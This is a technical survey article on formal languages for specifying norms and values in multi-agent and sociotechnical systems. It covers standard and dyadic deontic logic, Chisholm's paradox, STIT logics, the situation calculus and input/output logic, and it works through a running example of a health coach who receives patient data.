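# Formal specification languages for norms and values in multi-agent and sociotechnical systems

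## Norms, values and what a specification has to express

A formal specification language for norms and values is a notation, with exact syntax and meaning, for writing down what people, organisations and software agents may expect of each other, and which values those expectations should serve. Contracts, hospital policies and data-protection laws already set out such expectations in ordinary prose. A formal version is useful when software has to work with them, because it gives each rule one agreed meaning that a program can evaluate. This makes it much easier for a program that handles medical records to decide whether it may pass one on, for an auditor to find the transfers that broke a rule in a log of several thousand, and for a designer to check before launch whether the rules would protect patients if everybody followed them.

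### Sociotechnical systems

The usual setting is a *sociotechnical system*, which consists of people and organisations and the software and data through which they interact. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives a compact model of one. A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in how the system is specified or run. A *principal* is a stakeholder who is active in the system and can choose its own actions. An *agent* is software that acts on a principal's behalf, and *resources* are the databases, sensors, services and devices that agents use. Not every stakeholder is a principal. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not, because she makes no decisions in the process. A specification that recorded only the principals' wishes would therefore omit hers, even though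 she has a great deal at stake.

A sociotechnical system has two architectures. The *technical architecture* fixes which actions participants can perform on the resources, and the *social architecture* consists of the roles and the norms between them. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) shows why a specification needs both. In its hospital example, the records software lets a physician open a patient's file only with the patient's consent, but opens the files of all emergency patients once the authorities declare a national emergency. The software cannot stop a physician who has read a file from telling somebody about it, so the hospital prohibits disclosure through a norm in the social architecture.

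*Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, lists further threats that a purely technical description misses. A physician forgets to log out, and a passer-by reads the screen. A hospital gives an outside doctor temporary credentials during a disaster, and the password is correct and the access log looks fine. A short session timeout, meant as protection, can backfire by pushing busy staff to store their passwords in the browser. If engineers write down only the mechanisms, the specification omits the ban on disclosure, since no mechanism corresponds to it.

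### A patient, a vault and a third party

The example used from here on extends a scenario in *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016), based on a case that Health Level Seven, a standards body for health information systems, was considering at the time. A patient signs up with a cloud-based health vault provider, which stores records such as blood pressure readings from a wearable device. The patient may consent to a third party, such as a health coach, receiving data from the vault, and may later withdraw that consent. Third parties must not forward the data they receive, and may face sanctions if they do.

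The running example keeps those parties and that ban, and adds two clauses:

- A third party that receives a patient's data from the vault must not forward it to anyone else.
- If the third party does forward the data, it must notify the patient within a day.
- In an emergency, the third party may forward the data.

Both additions resemble examples in the literature. Chopra and Singh mention a commitment to inform patients when someone violates a ban on disclosing their information. The emergency clause resembles US health privacy law (HIPAA). As Kafalı and colleagues describe it, physicians ordinarily need a patient's consent to share information with the family, but not in a national emergency, when the patient may be unable to consent.

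The clauses are short, but they leave unclear whether a coach who forwards data in a real emergency must still notify the patient. The coach need not if the notice is a remedy for a breach, because there was no breach, but must if the duty applies to any forwarding. On the first reading, the second clause is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, an obligation that applies because someone has violated another one. A drafter can leave the choice between these readings open in prose but must make it when writing the clauses in a formal language.

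### Norms and values

A *norm* is a standard for how parties ought to behave toward each other, which they can obey or violate. A *value*, such as privacy or safety, is something people consider good across situations and use to judge outcomes.

Norms and values are connected, but neither can replace the other. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, imagine the stakeholders of a driverless-car system, who value safety, privacy, speed and comfort, deliberating and agreeing on a set of norms. One norm lets the manufacturer record operational data but forbids it to share them with third parties without consent. The stakeholders could have agreed on different norms, since "values of course don't determine norms". The norms they chose also have gaps. A manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements violates none of them, yet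 the passengers have lost privacy. Similarly, a health coach who never forwards a patient's readings but mines them to sell the patient supplements complies with all three clauses of the running example. A specification language needs values to record what is wrong in these cases. It also needs norms, because valuing privacy does not by itself give a patient a claim against anyone in particular.

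Values also help explain why people follow norms. *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues), where MAS stands for multi-agent systems, defines a moral norm as one that, when followed, leads to behaviour that promotes a shared value. People who share the value have a motive to comply that others lack, because violating the norm would mean acting against the value. Even someone who holds every relevant value may find that two of them conflict, as when entering a burning house could save a victim but kill the rescuer. Such conflicts create a need for *value preferences*, a principal's ranking or weighting of values, which may change with context.

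"Norm" can also mean what people normally do. If most health coaches quietly pass data to analytics firms, forwarding data is the descriptive norm in that trade, but the ban on forwarding it is still the prescriptive norm. Here, "norm" is always used in the prescriptive sense.

### The basic vocabulary

An *obligation* is what a party must do, a *prohibition* what it must not do, and a *permission* what it may do. In the running example, the duty to notify is an obligation, the ban on forwarding is a prohibition, and the emergency clause is a permission.

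A *power* is the ability to change the norms between parties through a recognised act. When the patient in Chopra and Singh's scenario fills in the consent form, the vault provider comes under a duty to authorise the coach within a day. A power is distinct from a permission, and a party can have either without the other. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, describes an administrator who admits people to a scientific network by creating their accounts, and who must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she does so without approval, the account still exists and the newcomer is a member, at least until someone revokes it, though she may face a penalty. Balke and colleagues repeat an older example in which a priest marries a couple against his church's instructions and is reprimanded, but the couple are still married. "Must", "may" and "must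 not" cannot by themselves describe a forbidden act that still takes effect.

Consent is the power that matters most in health data, and Murukannaiah and colleagues report two competing accounts of it. One treats consent as an inner choice, the other as a communicative act that confers powers on someone else. Only the communicative act produces an event that software can record.

A *norm schema* is a norm stated in general terms, and a *norm instance* is its application to particular parties and events. For example, "Third parties must not forward patients' data" is a schema, and one instance of it is that this coach must not forward the readings she received from this patient's vault last Tuesday. Violations apply to instances, so one patient's instance can be violated while ten thousand others are not. All the norms in force in a system make up its *normative system*.

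Designers have two broad ways to get a norm obeyed. *Regimentation* means building the system so that nobody can violate the norm; a *sanction* is a response to compliance or violation, usually a penalty. The standard example of regimentation is a station barrier that opens only for a valid ticket. Balke and colleagues point out that a determined traveller can break the barrier, so even here regimentation prevents violations only in most cases. They also observe that regimentation suits prohibitions much better than obligations. A system can block an action, but it cannot make an autonomous party act. For example, the vault provider can refuse data to a coach who lacks consent, but it cannot make the coach write to the patient.

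A system can sanction a violation only if it can observe it, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan explain in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* edited by Villata (2018). Speeding fines, for example, require a way to measure speed. If a coach forwards a file from her own laptop, the vault's log doesn't record it, so the first clause of the example is hard to regiment and almost as hard to enforce with sanctions.

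Much of the mathematics in this field is based on the *transition system*, a model made of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. Alechina and her co-authors define it as a triple (S, R, V). S is a finite, non-empty set of states. R is the set of possible steps, each a pair of states (where the step starts and where it ends), and V assigns to each state the basic facts that are true in it. In the labelled version, each step also has the name of an action. They assume that some step is possible from every state, so a complete history, or *run*, goes on forever.

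A small model of the running example needs three states. In s₀ the coach holds the data and has told nobody. The action *forward* leads to s₁, where "forwarded" is true, and *notify* leads from s₁ to s₂, where "forwarded" and "notified" are both true. In every state the coach may also *wait*, which takes two days and changes nothing else. If we ignore emergencies, a breach of the ban can be detected from a single state, because "forwarded" is true in s₁. Detecting a breach of the one-day deadline requires looking at the path, because a coach who forwards, waits and then notifies passes through the same three states as one who notifies at once. Some norms are therefore about states and others are about histories, and a language that can describe only states cannot express the deadline unless someone adds a clock to the model.

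### What a language has to express

In a short research agenda, Murukannaiah and colleagues propose what a language for such systems should be able to express, but they do not present a finished language. It should describe the particular principals and agents and the normative relationships between them. It should capture time, meaning constraints on what happens and in what order; the strength of norms, as a basis for settling conflicts between them; and context, which may, for instance, change what follows from a violation. It should also record each principal's value preferences, either as a ranking or as numbers.

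The second clause of the example shows what each item is for. *If the third party does forward the data, it must notify the patient within a day.*

A norm that omits the principals and their relationship, such as "notification shall occur within a day", doesn't specify who has failed if no notification occurs or who may demand an explanation. Practical formats often omit this information. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a consent directive is a triple ⟨grantee, target, effect⟩: a health professional, a clinical episode or record, and either Permit or Deny. The triple is enough to decide who may open a file, but it cannot express what the professional owes the patient afterwards.

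If the specification cannot express time, the clause becomes "notify the patient", and no one can ever show that the coach has broken it, because a coach who has been silent for ten years might still write tomorrow. The specification must also express order. Otherwise, a line in the sign-up terms, sent before anything was forwarded, would count as the notice.

Strength matters once a second norm turns up. Suppose the coach forwards the data to investigators, and a court forbids her to tell the patient. With two norms of equal standing she violates one whatever she does, and her agent has no ground for choosing. In *Revani*, Kafalı and colleagues use the same word for something they can define exactly. Write each norm with an antecedent (when it applies) and a consequent (what it is about), and let ⊢ mean "entails". Then commitment i is stronger than commitment j if and only if

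antecedent_j ⊢ antecedent_i and consequent_i ⊢ consequent_j.

One commitment is stronger than another if it applies wherever the other does and requires at least as much. "Notify within a day after any forwarding" is stronger than "notify within a week after forwarding outside an emergency". For prohibitions the second condition is reversed, because a stronger prohibition forbids more. This ordering helps a designer tighten or relax a norm in a controlled way. The coach cannot use it to decide whether the court order takes priority over the duty to notify; for that the language needs a separate ranking of the norms.

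If a specification cannot express context, every breach of a norm gets the same penalty. A coach who notified the patient on the third day because the patient was unconscious until then is penalised like one who was hiding a sale. A system can account for circumstances in two ways. The third clause of the example writes an exception into the norms, so forwarding in an emergency is not a violation. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2021), in *Hercule*, describe the alternative, in which a physician shares a patient's information with a specialist in a medical emergency despite a prohibition, and an auditor later decides whether the violation was justified. With a written exception, the physician knows in advance that sharing is allowed. An auditor can deal with emergencies that no drafter foresaw, but only if the system lets the physician break the rule.

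Value preferences are the easiest item to overlook because the clause seems complete without them. Suppose the coach's agent can either ring the family's shared phone now or leave a message in the patient's private account, which she will read this evening. Both satisfy the clause, and which is better depends on how the patient ranks privacy against safety. That ranking may reverse with the situation. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety before privacy when travelling, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, he doesn't need to give up that privacy. A ranking is enough to choose between the phone and the private message, but weighing a small loss of privacy against a large gain in safety calls for numbers. Murukannaiah and colleagues warn, however, that value preferences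 cannot in general be read as the expected utilities of game theory. Preferences are also hard to elicit, because people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas predict their real behaviour poorly, so the researchers want agents to learn preferences from what their principals do.

### From deontic logic to normative multi-agent systems

The oldest source of these languages is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Chopra and Singh call the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright its father. Von Wright also divided prescriptions into parts that resemble the fields of a data format: who acts, what they do, in what circumstances, and whether the norm commands, permits or forbids it. Another source is law, where Wesley Hohfeld's 1913 articles distinguish powers and liabilities from rights and duties.

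Computer scientists took up norms for a practical reason. A conventional specification rules out illegal behaviour and so, as Balke and colleagues stress, cannot state what should happen when it occurs anyway. In 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot distinguished regimentation from regulation, in which the norms are explicit and the parties choose whether to comply. Research on multi-agent systems then drew on sociology; Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) present normative multi-agent systems as an example of applying sociological theory to agent design. Researchers did not come to agree on what a norm is. Balke and colleagues consider complete consensus impossible and work with three definitions of a normative multi-agent system. One is based on the social function of norms, another on agents' freedom to break norms and sometimes to change them, and the third on the mechanisms that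 create, monitor and enforce them.

The number of specification languages has grown. Sileno (2024), in *Normware engineering opportunities and open problems*, lists two dozen notations for computational regulation and complains of "extreme dispersion". *JustAct* (2025) describes the purpose of normative specification languages as capturing powers, duties, rights, obligations and permissions between actors, so that software can enforce them systematically. That description omits values, which have mostly been treated in a separate literature.

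The main approaches differ in what they take a norm, or a value, to be:

- In classical deontic logic, an obligation is a statement about ideal worlds, the ones in which everybody does as they ought.
- Logics of defeasible reasoning treat norms as rules that have exceptions, with priorities to settle clashes between them.
- Researchers who care most about accountability treat a norm as an expectation that one named party has of another, with a life cycle from creation to satisfaction or violation.
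- For the designers of languages such as eFLINT, the subject of *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), norms are executable rules, and a program tracks their effects as events arrive.
- In work on verification, norms are constraints on a transition system, which a designer can choose and check before anyone uses the system.
- Builders of agents based on language models often write norms in natural language and rely on the model to interpret them.
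- Formal work on values treats a value as a preference over states of the world, so that a norm serves privacy to the degree that applying it leads to states that privacy ranks higher.

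## Norms as statements about ideal worlds

Deontic logic treats a norm as a statement that is either true or false. "The coach must not forward the readings" is true if she doesn't forward them in any ideal world, meaning a world where everybody does as they ought. This gives norms an exact meaning with very little notation. But the approach fails as soon as somebody breaks a rule, and researchers have since done much work to repair it.

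### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one symbol, O, to propositional logic. For any sentence p, Op means "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses O to define prohibition and permission. O¬p means that p is prohibited, and Pp, defined as ¬O¬p, means that p is permitted, or not prohibited.

The meaning of O comes from *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. Each world has a non-empty set of worlds that are ideal relative to it. Op is true in a world if p is true in all of its ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one of them. Let f stand for "the coach forwards the data" and n for "the coach notifies the patient". The first clause of the running example is then O¬f.

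On top of propositional logic, SDL needs two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op.

D holds because there is always at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it. Necessitation is odd because it makes every tautology obligatory, even if no agents exist. Logicians mostly tolerate it because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics.

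This exactness makes SDL useful for checking and drafting specifications. Its axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true in every such model, and a program can decide whether any finite list of formulas is consistent. For example, if a court order forbids the notice that the coach owes the patient, the specification contains both On and O¬n. D rules out this combination, so a checker can report the conflict before anyone faces it. SDL also derives narrower bans from broader ones. Let a stand for "the recipient is an advertiser". Since ¬f implies ¬(f ∧ a), the ban O¬f yields O¬(f ∧ a), and the drafter doesn't have to list advertisers separately. This step uses a derived rule called *inheritance*: if p → q is a theorem, so is Op → Oq.

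SDL treats permission as only the absence of prohibition, so it cannot represent cases that the norms do not address. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the storage of people's search data before any law dealt with it. SDL still has to classify such storage as obligatory, optional or prohibited.

SDL's other limit is that it cannot represent how acts create norms. An attendant who says "you may park here for one hour" grants a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one. Only the report is clearly true or false, so many logicians take SDL to be a logic of such reports. It can state that the vault provider must authorise the coach, but it cannot show how the patient's consent created that duty.

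### Two paradoxes

Inheritance also causes a problem that Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. Under this rule, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. In the running example, On implies O(n ∨ s), where s is "the coach sells the data", so a coach who sells the data without notifying anyone fulfills one of her obligations.

Some logicians regard this as a confusion, because On is still in force and she has violated it. That reply is adequate for a tool that lists violations, but less adequate for one that counts fulfilled duties or shows the coach a list of things she ought to do. Dropping inheritance removes the paradox but also the useful inference about advertisers. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes replacing the ideal-worlds construction with a preference relation, on the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted.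 It leaves open which kind of preference relation would work best.

Roderick Chisholm's paradox, published in 1963, is more damaging. It arises in the running example if we read the duty to notify as a remedy for a breach and add the sensible rule that a coach who has forwarded nothing should not tell the patient otherwise. We can then derive a contradiction in ten lines.

1. O¬f. The coach ought not to forward the data.
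2. O(¬f → ¬n). It ought to be that if she does not forward, she does not notify.
3. f → On. If she forwards, she ought to notify.
4. f. She forwards.
5. O(¬f → ¬n) → (O¬f → O¬n). An instance of K.
6. O¬f → O¬n. From lines 2 and 5.
7. O¬n. From lines 1 and 6.
8. On. From lines 3 and 4.
9. On → ¬O¬n. An instance of D.
10. ¬O¬n. From lines 8 and 9, contradicting line 7.

The story itself is consistent, since people do break rules and other rules cover what they should do next. But the formulas contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a compliance checker built on them could prove that the coach must sell the data. Without line 4 the formulas are consistent, so a designer who checks the rules before launch will find no fault. The contradiction appears only when the first coach breaks the ban, which is when people need the specification.

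O stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form would make one of them redundant. If we write the duty to notify as O(f → n), it follows from the ban alone, because ¬f implies f → n. The ban also implies O(f → ¬n), so the formula no longer distinguishes a duty to notify from a duty not to notify. If we instead write the rule against false notices as ¬f → O¬n, it follows from the fact that she forwards, since a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true.

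Dropping D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which tells the same story about a broken promise and an apology, gives three reasons:

- Lines 7 and 8 still stand, so the coach faces a dilemma that the original rules did not contain.
- The dilemma spreads. From On and O¬n, necessitation and K yield Or for any sentence r whatever, so everything becomes obligatory.
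- Lines 1 and 8 together give O(¬f ∧ n), a duty not to forward the data and also to notify the patient of having forwarded it. Logicians call this the *pragmatic oddity*.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) attributes the problem to the inference itself. It uses answer set programming, where a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules and constraints. It treats an obligation as a constraint on which sets are acceptable, and the program may not use that constraint as a premise. This restriction would stop the derivation at line 7. Most logicians have instead changed what a conditional obligation means.

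### Ranking worlds from better to worse

SDL divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot represent some violations as worse than others, a distinction that duties to make amends depend on. *Dyadic* deontic logic ranks worlds instead. Its basic formula is O(q|p), "it ought to be that q, given p". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics, this is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Oq abbreviates O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

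In the running example there are four kinds of world to rank:

| Rank | Does the coach forward? | Does she notify? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes |
| Third | Yes | Yes |
| Worst | Yes | No |

In the best world overall, she does not forward, so O¬f is true. The best world without forwarding has no notice in it, so O(¬n|¬f) is true. The best world with forwarding is the one where she notifies, so O(n|f) is true. All three obligations can hold even if she has forwarded. The clauses are also independent again. Swapping the bottom two rows, for example, makes the duty to notify false but leaves the other two obligations true.

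This repair works, but it leaves a problem when the coach has already forwarded the data and wants to know what to do now. O(n|f) and f are both true, but On does not follow, because On is about the best worlds of all, and in those worlds she has nothing to report. The model makes O¬n true instead.

The inference she wants, from p and O(q|p) to Oq, is called *factual detachment*. Hansson's semantics instead supports *deontic detachment*, which goes from Op and O(q|p) to Oq. A logic that allowed both without restriction would reproduce Chisholm's contradiction. Factual detachment also causes problems by itself, as James Forrester showed in 1984 with the example that if a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to do it gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, it follows by factual detachment that he ought to kill her gently.

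A common compromise is to detach obligations only from conditions that can no longer be changed. If □p means "p is settled", then □p and O(q|p) give Oq. Since nobody can recall forwarded data, the coach ought to notify. But the rule also derives obligations it shouldn't. All the best worlds where she forwards the data (f) are worlds where she forwards it, so O(f|f) is trivially true, and with □f it gives Of. Once she has broken the ban, it follows that she ought to have done what she did, and the logic no longer represents the breach.

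José Carmo and Andrew Jones block that step by requiring that both q and ¬q still be possible. Their system also separates ideal obligations from actual ones. The coach's ideal obligation is to neither forward nor notify, while her actual obligation is to notify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is "actually" fixed in this system depends on what people have decided to do. A coach who has decided to forward, but has not yet done so, would already have an actual obligation to notify and only an ideal obligation not to forward. This makes it too easy to escape an obligation, since she can still change her mind.

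The formal details have also needed repair, though exact definitions at least let people find the mistakes. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of Carmo and Jones's semantic conditions, the revised logic that Carmo and Jones published in 2022, and a 2025 repository on deontic logic in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

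Dyadic logic also has a problem with ordinary, unbroken rules. If the coach must not forward the data, people naturally infer that she must not forward them on a Tuesday. Dyadic logic does not permit this inference in general, because the best worlds may not be Tuesday worlds, and the best Tuesday worlds may be ones where she forwards the data. Parent (2026) calls this the strengthening problem in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. Allowing all such inferences would rule out every exception, but allowing none would mean that a general rule gives no guidance in particular cases.

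Exceptions cause a stranger problem, which Parent, following John Horty, illustrates with table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In dyadic logic these two rules imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. If you were served asparagus in one of the best worlds, that world would also be among the best of those where you are served asparagus, so you would have to eat with your fingers by the second rule and not eat with them by the first.

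If any two worlds can be compared, the emergency clause has the same problem, even though it only grants a permission. Where e is "there is an emergency", O¬f and P(f|e) imply O¬e, meaning that there ought not to be an emergency. The same argument gives a worse result if the exception instead lets the coach forward the data when the patient asks her to. It then proves that the patient ought not to make this harmless request, merely because asking triggers an exception, whereas the conclusion about emergencies sounds acceptable because nobody wants them.

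Parent's own remedy adds a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are, and a way to withdraw conclusions when new information arrives. Logics that start from an explicit list of rules, such as input/output logic, handle exceptions more directly, while rankings handle violations better. In 2014, Horty identified combining the two as an open problem. In a survey of dyadic logic, Parent avoids the name "standard deontic logic" (SDL) because it suggests that the system is still a recognised standard.

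### Who ought to do it

So far O has applied to whole sentences, and the person who owes the duty appears only inside them. To bring her out, logicians add an operator for agency. Write [c]p for "the coach sees to it that p", and let d be "the data reach an outsider". Two readings of a confidentiality clause now come apart:

- O¬[c]d: the coach must not bring it about that the data reach an outsider.
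- O[c]¬d: the coach must see to it that the data do not reach an outsider.

A coach whose unlocked laptop is stolen has violated only the second. Contracts written in English routinely blur this difference, but a drafter who has to choose between these formulas will at least notice it.

STIT logics, named after the phrase "sees to it that", give the operator an exact meaning. At any moment, each agent has a set of available choices, and each choice rules out some possible futures. [c]p is true if p holds in every future that the coach's actual choice leaves open. She can see to it that she sends the patient a message, but not that the patient reads it, because in some of the remaining futures the patient doesn't. A further condition, *independence of agents*, says that every combination of the agents' choices is possible, so the coach's choice cannot remove an option that the vault provider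 has at the same moment.

Horty objects to defining what an agent ought to do as what ought to be the case about her actions, which would make "the coach ought to notify" simply O[c]n. His counterexample is a gambler with $5. If the gambler bets, he may win another $5 or lose what he has, and if he doesn't bet, he keeps his $5. He bets in all the best worlds, since those are the ones where he bets and wins, so the definition implies that he ought to bet. But nothing in the story favours betting over not betting. The definition depends only on the best outcomes, so it leaves out the worlds where he bets and loses, even though he can't control whether he wins.

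*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) starts from minimal models in which an ideal may be unachievable even if all the agents act together. To respect the principle that "ought" implies "can", a specification needs extra conditions that tie the ideals to the choices agents have.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, build such a tie into the models. At each moment, at least one of an agent's available actions counts as allowed. The formula O_c p is true if p holds in every future compatible with the coach taking an allowed action. An obligation therefore depends on what she can do, and the lucky win has no special influence on it. Each agent has a separate operator because duties usually fall on individuals. The logic takes the list of allowed actions as given, so someone still has to decide what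 belongs on it.

### Obligation as the best expected outcome

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) introduces Deontic Action Model Logic, in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value, given what she knows. Each world has a number for how desirable it is. An *action model* lists the options that one agent has at a decision point and how each would change what the agents know. An option's expected value is the average value of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it, with all of them treated as equally likely. The formula O_i(U, α|φ) means that agent i ought to perform α, from the options in U, under condition φ. It is true if φ holds after the action and no other option has a higher expected value.

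The main illustration is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuer doesn't know which. Flood water is coming, and she has enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if she blocks the right shaft, none if she blocks the wrong one, and nine if she blocks neither. In the best worlds she blocks the right shaft, so a logic of best worlds implies that she ought to block one shaft or the other. This repeats the gambler's mistake. In Cignarale's logic, blocking either shaft has an average value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9, so she ought to block neither.

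The answer assumes that the two locations are equally likely. If the rescuer assigned probability q to the miners being in A, blocking A would save 10q miners on average and would be the better option once q exceeded 90 per cent. The logic cannot yet express such probabilities, which Cignarale leaves to future work.

A second example resembles the duty to notify. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but never if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time regardless. Alice doesn't know about the allergy, so she values the first drug at 50 and the second at 40. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the value of the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. The logic can state that Bethany ought to inform Alice if Alice, once she knows of the allergy, ought to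 give the second drug.

But the result depends mostly on that condition. Bethany considers the same two outcomes possible whether or not she speaks, worth 0 and 40, so her options tie at 20. If the condition is replaced with a trivial one, the logic implies both that she ought to speak and that she ought to do nothing.

Cignarale proves completeness, meaning that every formula true in all the models has a proof. He uses reduction axioms to rewrite any formula containing the new obligation operator into an equivalent one without it. Each rewriting lowers a measure of complexity, so the process ends, and the resulting formula belongs to the older logic of action models, which is known to be complete.

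One of these axioms wrongly equates "i ought to do α under condition ¬φ" with "α is possible, and it is not the case that i ought to do α under condition φ". The Miners' Puzzle gives a counterexample when α is blocking A and φ is a tautology. The right-hand side is true, because the rescuer has no duty to block A. The left-hand side is false, because it requires a contradiction to hold after the action. The two sides agree if the right-hand side also requires α to have the highest expected value.

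In the health coach example, this approach gives the agent a way to choose under uncertainty, which SDL does not. It is less suitable as a language for writing norms. An obligation is true only if its condition φ is true, so "notify if you have forwarded" is false until somebody forwards, and the duty cannot be recorded in advance. The ban on forwarding has no formula of its own and affects the result only through the numbers attached to worlds. Since the best option is always obligatory, nobody can do more than duty requires. If a daily phone call would be best for the patient, the coach has a duty to make it.

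### Obligations that come and go

In Chisholm's derivation, all the obligations hold at once. In the running example, they can hold at different times, because the coach has a duty to refrain before she forwards anything and a duty to notify afterwards. Adding time therefore removes much of the difficulty here, but not in every case. Suppose a file must not contain the patient's name, but must carry a warning label if it does. Both duties apply to the same file at the same moment, so adding time does not separate them.

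The logic of Rong and Ding has temporal operators, with X for "at the next moment" and another for "until". If each step is an hour, twenty-four X's in front of a duty place it a day ahead. The logic can also express a version of power. Let a be "the vault provider authorises the coach". The patient's power of consent is then ◇[p]X O_v[v]a, meaning that it is possible for the patient (p) to see to it that, at the next moment, the vault provider (v) ought to see to it that a.

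Rong and Ding concede that this captures physical ability better than legal power. For example, a person may be able to sign a form but lack the legal power to make the signature valid. They also don't represent to whom a duty is owed, because a logic that did so would need principles for combining duties owed to different people.

The logic is provably complete and decidable, so a program can in principle check any specification written in it, though checking may be slow in practice. For a closely related temporal STIT logic, the decision problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so the worst cases become unmanageable very quickly as formulas grow.

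An older approach attaches norms directly to actions. In the 1950s Alan Anderson defined Op as "necessarily, if not p, then a violation has occurred", which reduces obligation to ordinary necessity plus a marker for violations. John-Jules Meyer later combined this with a logic of programs. An action α is forbidden if every way of carrying it out ends in a state marked as a violation, and obligatory if not doing α always ends in such a state. These definitions are concrete for a programmer, but they fail to forbid an action that passes through a bad state and ends in a good one, such as exposing a file for a minute and then deleting it. Later authors therefore added norms about the states along the way.

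*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) examines how a program can keep track of duties over a long series of actions. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing change. A *situation* is the sequence of actions performed since an initial situation S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. A long-standing difficulty is the *frame problem* of specifying what each action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. The usual solution is to write one axiom for each changeable fact, under which the fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false.

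Kalala and colleagues treat obligation in the same way. As in SDL, something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in all the situations that are ideal relative to that one. One long axiom specifies how each action changes which situations are ideal. Actions can create duties, end them, or leave them unchanged. In their example, an employee who unlocks a door acquires a duty to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager, which ends when the employee does so.

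Under their correctness theorem, the right actions create duties, and a duty persists until its content becomes true, when it stops. They print only the proof for stopping. They also extend *regression*, a step-by-step procedure for rewriting a question about the situation after many actions as a question about S₀.

The duty to notify the patient fits this pattern well, since forwarding creates it and notifying ends it. The formalism captures the reading on which any forwarding, permitted or not, requires a notice. It cannot yet express the idea that the notice makes up for a breach, because Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, so a coach who never notifies anyone just continues to have the duty.

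The ban on forwarding fits less well. By the theorem, a duty ends as soon as an action leaves its content true, which is right for a duty to lock a door. But if the patient's consent creates a duty to keep the data confidential, the coach discharges that duty the next time she does anything that leaves the data confidential, such as opening her email.

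## Norms as rules with exceptions and priorities

A rule-based logic starts from an explicit list of norms and derives the obligations that follow from them in a given situation. It does not rely on ideal worlds or treat the norms themselves as true or false. It can handle breaches and exceptions without contradiction, but when two norms conflict, someone usually has to decide which one takes priority.

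### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1937, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the problem behind this approach. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Don't forward patients' data" is neither true nor false, so on this definition it can't be a premise or a conclusion. Yet a coach who hears that order and knows that the file in front of her contains a patient's data can obviously infer that she should not forward it.

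The puzzle disappears if norms have truth values. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, names Kalinowski as the most prominent defender of that position, but describes the opposite view as the apparent consensus and traces it to Aristotle, who separated assertions from requests. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* takes an intermediate position. A norm has a proposition as its content, and issuing the norm in the right circumstances makes that proposition true, much as the parking attendant makes it true that you may park by saying so. Ordinary logic then applies to the propositions. This works well for a single authority, but if a contract requires the coach to notify the patient and a court forbids it, both propositions seem to be true, which standard deontic logic rules out.

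Rule-based logics avoid the dilemma by asking something else. They take the norms and the facts as given and define which obligations result.

### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. As Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, presents it, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "given a, it ought to be x". The pair has no truth value. A set of norms N and a set of facts A together produce an output, which is the set of obligations in force. The simplest operation is

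out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))),

where Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A. The formula describes three steps. Work out what follows from the facts, collect the conclusions of all norms whose conditions are among the results, and add whatever follows from those conclusions.

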